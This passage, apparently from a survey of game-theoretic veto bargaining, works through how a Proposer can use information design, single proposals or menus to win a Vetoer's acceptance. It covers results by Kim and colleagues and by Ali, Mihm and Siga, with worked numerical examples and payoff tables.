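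Menus help Proposer by sorting the Vetoers who might accept something. After this experiment there are only two types of Vetoer, one expecting an ideal of 1/3 and the other an ideal of $-2/3$. The second type refuses every positive policy, so Proposer can bargain only with the first. She wouldn't choose Proposer's own ideal if he added it to the menu, and if he added 1/3, she would choose that instead of 2/3. Full delegation, his best menu when Vetoer knows her ideal, would now give him a payoff of only $-0.630$.

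These results cover every mechanism that lets Vetoer refuse after seeing the outcome. Proposer could do better if Vetoer could commit earlier. In the running example, they might agree to reveal her ideal publicly and then set policy halfway between her ideal and his. Each would lose 1/3 on average, which is no worse for Vetoer than the status quo and better for Proposer than $-0.407$. But Vetoer would want to back out whenever her ideal turned out to be negative.

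### What Vetoer loses

Proposer asks for the most that Vetoer will accept after good news, which leaves Vetoer indifferent between accepting and refusing. Vetoer's average payoff is $-1/3$, the same as if she ignored the experiment and always vetoed, keeping the status quo.

| What Vetoer learns | Policy | Chance of change | Proposer's payoff | Vetoer's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Status quo | 0% | −1 | −0.333 | −1.333 |
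| Her exact ideal | Single proposal of 2/3 | 33% | −0.704 | −0.185 | −0.889 |
| Her exact ideal | Full delegation | 50% | −0.667 | −0.167 | −0.833 |
| Only whether it exceeds −1/3 | Single proposal of 2/3 | 67% | −0.407 | −0.333 | −0.741 |

The second and fourth rows have the same proposal, 2/3, and differ only for Vetoers with ideals between $-1/3$ and 1/3. These Vetoers would refuse the proposal if they knew their ideals, but they accept it under the experiment. They make up half of those who accept, and their losses cancel out the gains of the other half. Those with ideals below zero end up worse off than under the status quo, and no policy that Proposer prefers to the status quo would have made them better off.

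Although Vetoer gains nothing, the total payoff is the largest in the table. Moving policy from 0 to 2/3 raises the total whenever $v$ is above $-1/3$, because Proposer then gains more than Vetoer loses. In this example, the single proposal is best for Proposer and also gives the two sides the largest total possible under any scheme that offers only one policy besides the status quo. This overlap is a coincidence of the uniform distribution with an upper limit of 1.

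A Vetoer who controls the information is in a stronger position. In the veto bargaining model in *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), she knows her ideal policy, which is never negative, and can show Proposer evidence about it before he makes his proposal. Proposer always wants a higher policy, so if he knew her ideal, he would leave her no better off than the status quo. She therefore has reason to prove only that her ideal lies in a certain range. The paper shows that equilibria of this game can come arbitrarily close to any pair of average payoffs that an outside designer of Proposer's information could arrange. In some of these equilibria, she is worse off than if she had no evidence to show.

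### Which promises Proposer has to keep

Proposer does not need to promise that his offer is final. Vetoer refuses only when the experiment has shown that her ideal is below $-1/3$, and Proposer then has no better offer to make. She gains nothing by refusing in the hope of a concession, so Proposer avoids the problem that undermines the seller who keeps cutting his price.

Proposer must commit to the experiment. If he privately knew $v$ and could only talk, Vetoer would ignore him, because he would praise his proposal whatever $v$ was.

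Hard evidence may not solve the problem either. Suppose Proposer knows $v$ and can prove any true statement about it. If $v$ is 0.9, he will prove it and propose 1 instead of 2/3. Once Vetoer expects this, if he proves only that $v$ exceeds $-1/3$, she will take it as a sign that $v$ isn't very high and refuse 2/3. Kim and colleagues find that voluntary disclosure can reproduce the best experiment only if good news gives Vetoer a posterior mean of exactly 1/2. Proposer then gets his ideal policy and has no reason to prove anything more.

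Disclosure can still work if Proposer commits to a proposal before learning $v$. Once he has committed to 2/3, he gains nothing by proving that $v$ is 0.9. There is then an equilibrium in which he reveals only whether $v$ is above the cut-off.

### Risk aversion, alignment and the choice of a think tank

A more risk-averse Proposer chooses a lower cut-off, makes a more modest proposal and faces fewer vetoes. If his losses in the running example were linear, he would reveal whether $v$ is positive and propose 1, which passes half the time. With equal weights on linear and quadratic losses, he would propose about 0.785, which passes 61 per cent of the time. With purely quadratic losses, he would propose 0.667, which passes 67 per cent of the time. Risk aversion similarly leads a Proposer who uses a menu to offer Vetoer a wider choice.

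When Vetoer is likely to be better aligned with him, Proposer also chooses a lower cut-off, but he makes a higher proposal. If ideals are uniform between $-1$ and 0.8, the best cut-off is about $-0.21$, and a proposal of 0.59 passes 56 per cent of the time. Raising the upper limit to 1 lowers the cut-off to $-0.33$ and raises the proposal to 0.67 and the chance of acceptance to 67 per cent. Kim and colleagues prove the general result for shifts that make higher ideals relatively more likely throughout the range, though they note that it is enough for the average ideal above every possible cut-off to rise.

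In the version published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2024, Kim and colleagues report the same main result and add a discussion of how Proposer could carry out the experiment in practice. Proposer can use an endorsement for this. In their summary for the journal, they suggest that an industry lobbyist facing a favourable legislature should seek the support of a free-market think tank, which will back deregulation unless the consequences would be catastrophic. They suggest a more centrist think tank if the legislature is more sceptical. Their examples are the American Enterprise Institute for the free-market kind and the Brookings Institution for the more centrist kind.

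Suppose the think tank knows $v$ and has an ideal policy of $v + b$. In the running example, the best bias is $b = 2/3$. The think tank prefers the proposal of 2/3 to the status quo if $v + b$ is at least 1/3, so with this bias it endorses the proposal exactly when $v$ is at least $-1/3$. A think tank that shared the legislator's preferences would endorse it only half as often. With an upper limit of 0.8 on the legislator's ideal policy, the best bias falls to about 0.51. The lobbyist therefore wants a think tank that leans his way, but not so far that its endorsement fails to persuade the legislator.

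## 2023 to 2026: which assumptions the single-proposal result needs

The proof that no menu can beat a single proposal when Proposer designs Vetoer's information requires four assumptions: Vetoer has quadratic losses, Proposer does not enjoy risk, Vetoer initially knows no more about her ideal than Proposer does, and Proposer cannot hide or falsify the result of his experiment. If any of the first three fails, a menu can again be better than a single proposal. If the fourth fails, Proposer may be unable to carry out the plan.

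### When Vetoer's losses are linear

A Vetoer with quadratic losses accepts any proposal up to twice her expected ideal, however uncertain she is. Kim and colleagues show that this rule fails if her loss is the distance between the policy and her ideal. They study a case with two possible ideals, both nonnegative. Suppose her ideal is 0.15 with probability 0.8 and 0.7 with probability 0.2, and Proposer's payoff is the policy itself, which cannot exceed 1.

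Under the status quo, Vetoer expects to lose $0.8 \times 0.15 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.26$. A proposal $p$ between the two ideals costs her

$$0.8\,(p - 0.15) + 0.2\,(0.7 - p) \;=\; 0.6p + 0.02,$$

so the most she accepts is 0.4. If she were certain that her ideal was 0.26, which is also its expected value here, she would accept anything up to 0.52. Two beliefs with the same mean now lead to different decisions, so the posterior mean no longer tells Proposer what will pass. With quadratic losses, the first steps away from the status quo would help her a great deal in the event that her ideal was 0.7, because she would be furthest from it there. With linear losses every step towards an ideal is worth the same, and the lower ideal is four times as likely.

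The average policy cannot exceed 0.52, whatever Proposer does. Vetoer's loss is the distance between the policy $a$ and her ideal $v$, which is at least $a - v$. Under the status quo, her expected loss equals her expected ideal. If she expects to lose no more than that, the average policy can be at most twice her expected ideal.

Proposer reaches this limit if both sides see the result of the experiment before he makes his proposal. After bad news, they know that Vetoer's ideal is 0.15. Good news, which arrives 55 per cent of the time, raises the probability of the higher ideal to 4/11. He proposes 0.3 after bad news and 0.7 after good news. Vetoer is indifferent each time and accepts, and the average policy is $0.45 \times 0.3 + 0.55 \times 0.7 = 0.52$.

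This plan uses two positive policies, so Proposer cannot copy it if he must make one offer without seeing the experiment's result. He could run the same experiment and propose 0.7, but Vetoer would refuse after bad news, and Proposer would earn 0.385. He does slightly better by revealing nothing and proposing 0.4. Kim and colleagues prove that, for linear and many other Proposer loss functions, one of these two plans is always his best when he can make only one proposal and Vetoer, without more information, would not accept the highest policy worth asking for.

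Suppose Proposer instead offers a menu of 0.3 and 0.7, with an experiment that leaves the probability of the higher ideal at either 0 (bad news) or 1/2 (good news). After bad news, Vetoer takes 0.3, which is as good for her as the status quo. After good news, she expects to lose 0.275 from either policy, and the usual convention for ties has her take 0.7. Good news arrives 40 per cent of the time, so his expected payoff is $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.46$. Kim and colleagues consider only single proposals in this case, so they do not report this figure, but it follows from their assumptions.

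| Proposer's plan | Probability of the higher ideal after the signal | Proposer's payoff | Vetoer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single proposal of 0.7 | 0 or 4/11 | 0.385 | −0.26 |
| Single proposal of 0.4 | 0.2 (no information) | 0.40 | −0.26 |
| Menu of 0.3 and 0.7 | 0 or 1/2 | 0.46 | −0.20 |
| 0.3 or 0.7, proposed after seeing the result | 0 or 4/11 | 0.52 | −0.26 |

Both sides do better with the menu than with the best single proposal. The menu needs a more convincing experiment than the plan in the last row, because a Vetoer with good news compares 0.7 with 0.3 as well as with the status quo. At a probability of 4/11, she would take 0.3. The gap of 0.06 between the menu and the limit is her information rent.

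A single proposal can still be optimal when losses are linear. If the higher ideal has a probability of at least 4/11, Vetoer accepts twice her expected ideal (up to 1) without any information, and no mechanism can do better. The menu of 0.3 and 0.7 beats every single proposal only when that probability is below about 0.27.

For probabilities in between, Proposer must also promise that his proposal is final. If the probability is 0.3, his best single proposal is 0.7, with an experiment that persuades Vetoer 82.5 per cent of the time. If she refuses, he knows that her ideal is 0.15, and he would like to propose 0.3 next. But if Vetoer expected this, she would refuse 0.7 even after good news and wait for 0.3, at least if she lost little by waiting. With quadratic losses, he doesn't need this promise, because he has nothing better to offer after a refusal.

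Even the simple form of the experiment depends on quadratic losses. In another of Kim and colleagues' examples, Vetoer's ideal is 0, 0.1 or 0.5, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Both sides have linear losses and see the experiment's result. If the experiment reveals the ideal exactly, Proposer offers 0, 0.2 or 1, and the average policy is 0.14. The best experiment with only two possible results gives an average of about 0.133. It can get Vetoers with an ideal of 0.5 to accept a high policy only by pooling some of those with an ideal of 0.1 with those whose ideal is 0, who reject any policy above 0.

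### When Proposer likes risk

A risk-averse Proposer merges different pieces of good news because he prefers a certain policy to an uncertain one with the same average. A risk-seeking Proposer, such as a lobbyist who earns a large bonus only for a sweeping reform, prefers to keep them separate.

Suppose Vetoer again has quadratic losses and Proposer's payoff from policy $a$ is $a^2$. Vetoer's ideal policy is 0.1 with probability 0.95 and 0.5 with probability 0.05. If both sides learn the ideal, Proposer proposes 0.2 or 1 and earns $0.95 \times 0.04 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.088$ on average. If neither learns anything, he proposes 0.24, twice her expected ideal, and earns 0.058.

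If only Vetoer sees the result, 0.058 is also the most Proposer can earn from a single proposal. Revealing her ideal to her and proposing 1, for instance, earns him 0.05. He earns 0.070 if he reveals her ideal to her and offers a menu of 0.2 and 0.8. A Vetoer with an ideal of 0.1 takes 0.2, while one with an ideal of 0.5 is equally far from both options and takes 0.8.

Kim and colleagues prove that full disclosure is best under persuasion first exactly when Proposer's payoff is a convex function of Vetoer's posterior mean. This condition requires a taste for risk and that no Vetoer have an ideal above 1/2. Vetoers with ideals above 1/2 strictly prefer accepting Proposer's ideal policy to vetoing it, so Proposer should pool them with less enthusiastic Vetoers to get more Vetoers to accept it. Kim and colleagues also point out that no single offer can reproduce the several positive policies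 that full disclosure leads to. That alone does not prove that a menu is better than a single proposal, but the example shows that it can be.

### When Vetoer already knows something

An experiment about Vetoer's ideal cannot change her mind if she already knows it. In the linear example, Proposer's best single proposal to such a Vetoer is 0.3, which everyone accepts. A menu of 0.3 and 1 gives him 0.44 on average, because a Vetoer with an ideal of 0.7 prefers 1 to 0.3. He could get no more even if he also knew her ideal.

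Between complete knowledge and complete ignorance, the advantage of a menu can be very small. Return to the running example, where Vetoer's ideal is uniform on $[-1, 1]$ and both sides have quadratic losses. Suppose that with probability $\rho$ she already knows her ideal and otherwise knows nothing, and that Proposer cannot tell which. For any proposal, the best experiment makes an uninformed Vetoer twice as likely to accept as an informed one. His best single proposal is therefore still 2/3, and it gives him

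$$-1 + \frac{8}{27}\,(2 - \rho).$$

If $\rho$ is 0.1, this is about $-0.437$. He can improve on it by also offering every policy between 2/3 and 1. An uninformed Vetoer who receives good news expects an ideal of 1/3, so she still takes 2/3, but informed Vetoers with ideals above 2/3 choose a higher policy. The single proposal is therefore no longer optimal if there is any chance that Vetoer knows her ideal.

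However, the Proposer gains very little from offering a menu. No mechanism can give him more than $-11/27$ from uninformed Vetoers or more than $-2/3$ from informed ones, so even the best menu improves on the single proposal by at most $\rho/27$, which is less than 0.004 when $\rho = 0.1$. If menus were even slightly harder to draft, he would have good reason to stay with one offer.

This calculation covers only one kind of partial knowledge. A legislator might instead have a rough idea of her ideal, and Proposer might have to design one experiment that works for legislators with different rough ideas. Kim and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they were studying, in separate work, how information affects bargaining when only Vetoer knows her preferences. Jenny Kim's December 2024 curriculum vitae (Kim 2024) lists no paper on the subject, and the general question seems to be open.

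### When Proposer cannot commit to an experiment

Suppose now that Proposer privately learns Vetoer's ideal $v$ and then decides what to tell her. In the running example, talk alone leaves Proposer with a payoff of $-1$, because Vetoer ignores it and rejects every positive proposal.

Proposer does better if he can prove things about $v$, even though he is free to keep quiet. In one equilibrium, he proves the exact value of $v$ whenever it is positive, because Vetoer treats anything vaguer as a sign that $v$ is low. His expected payoff is then $-0.583$, as in the 1978 model. In another equilibrium, he proves only that $v$ is not negative and proposes 1. Vetoer then expects an ideal of 1/2 and accepts, so Proposer gets his ideal policy and has no reason to prove anything more. His expected payoff across all values of $v$ is $-0.5$.

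Neither equilibrium gives him the $-0.407$ he would get from a binding experiment, because he would not settle for 2/3 when he could prove that $v$ was high. He can still get it by committing to the proposal of 2/3 before he learns $v$. Kim and colleagues cite work by Maria Titova for this result.

### When only Proposer knows what is on offer

Kim and colleagues also left open the case in which Proposer has expertise that Vetoer lacks. Ali, Mihm and Siga published a model of this case in November 2026. Proposer knows which policies are feasible and proposes one, which Vetoer may be unable to judge. The paper cites the Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles in 1919. Article X of the treaty committed member countries to help one another, and critics suspected that Woodrow Wilson had included it to move power from Congress to the president.

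The main example has eight feasible policies. A policy with characteristic $x$ is worth $x$ to Proposer and $2 - x$ to Vetoer, and the status quo is worth 0 to both. Each $x$ comes from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so a policy picked at random is worth 1 to each side on average and benefits both 86 per cent of the time. Vetoer can judge the proposal with probability 1/4. Otherwise she knows only that Proposer chose it.

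In equilibrium, she accepts proposals she cannot judge at random, about 17 per cent of the time. If she always accepted them, Proposer would often propose policies that harmed her, and she would do better to refuse. But he would have no reason to propose harmful policies if she always refused, so she would then do better to accept. At the 17 per cent rate, he proposes a harmful policy only if it is worth at least about three times as much to him as the best policy that benefits both. Across all sets of eight, he proposes a mutually beneficial policy 84 per cent of the time, yet only 34 per cent of his proposals pass.

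Proposer earns 0.58 on average and Vetoer earns 0.10. If Proposer could commit to proposing only mutually beneficial policies, he would earn 1.47 and she would earn 0.53. He would gain even by picking one of the eight policies at random. Vetoer would then accept whenever she could not judge the policy, so he would earn 0.90 and she would earn 1.03.

Vetoer's ignorance hurts Proposer here, whereas a Proposer with a binding experiment can exploit it. In this example, both sides' payoffs are proportional to the chance that Vetoer can judge the proposal, as long as that chance is below about two thirds. Raising it from 1/4 to 1/2 would double both payoffs because Vetoer would accept more of Proposer's policies, though the policies themselves would be no better. Ali, Mihm and Siga suggest that this gives lobbyists a reason to educate regulators, even though regulators then become better at spotting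 harmful proposals.

### Broad and narrow menus

Requiring several options can also reduce Vetoer's suspicion. Under the "rule of three" once used in US federal hiring, for example, the personnel office put forward three candidates and the hiring manager chose among them. In the model, a Vetoer who can judge the options takes the one she likes best or refuses them all, while one who cannot judge them either refuses or picks at random.

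A menu can help here even if Vetoer knows nothing about her own preferences, because it forces Proposer to include policies other than his favourite. In the menus that Kartik and colleagues studied, by contrast, Vetoer's choice reflects what she knows about her preferences. Vetoer gains from a random pick only if the average value of $x$ on the menu is below 2. With eight policies, this average is 2.72 for Proposer's favourite, 2.22 for his top two and 1.88 for his top three.

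| Options Proposer must offer | Chance of agreement | Proposer's payoff | Vetoer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 34% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Two | about 25% | at most 0.37 | above 0.10 |
| Three | at least 97% | at least 1.41 | at least 0.28 |

Ali, Mihm and Siga work out the cases of one and two options, and the bounds for three follow from the same model. Even if Proposer offers a menu of his three favorite policies, a Vetoer who cannot judge them gains on average by accepting. A Vetoer who can judge them gains more, since she can pick the least demanding. Both sides are therefore much better off than with a single proposal.

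Offering a menu of two policies leaves Proposer worse off than making a single proposal. With one proposal, he must choose between a policy that an informed Vetoer would accept and a harmful one that an uninformed Vetoer might accept. With two, he can offer one of each. An uninformed Vetoer expects this and refuses both, so only informed Vetoers ever agree. Informed Vetoers do better than before because they can always pick the good policy, so Vetoer's average payoff rises even though agreement becomes rarer.

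How broad a menu must be for an uninformed Vetoer to accept it depends on the number of feasible policies. With three or fewer, Proposer's favourite is worth accepting on average, so a single proposal works. With up to six, an uninformed Vetoer always accepts a menu of two. Ali, Mihm and Siga prove that when the number of policies is very large, she always accepts a menu containing more than a certain share of them and always refuses one containing less than another, possibly lower, share. In their example both shares are $1/e$, about 37 per cent. She would therefore be less willing to accept a shortlist of three from a hundred applicants than a single nomination.

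These results assume that Vetoer can judge either every option on the menu or none of them. If she had a separate chance of understanding each option, a long menu would almost certainly contain some she could judge, and Ali, Mihm and Siga note that the conclusions would differ.
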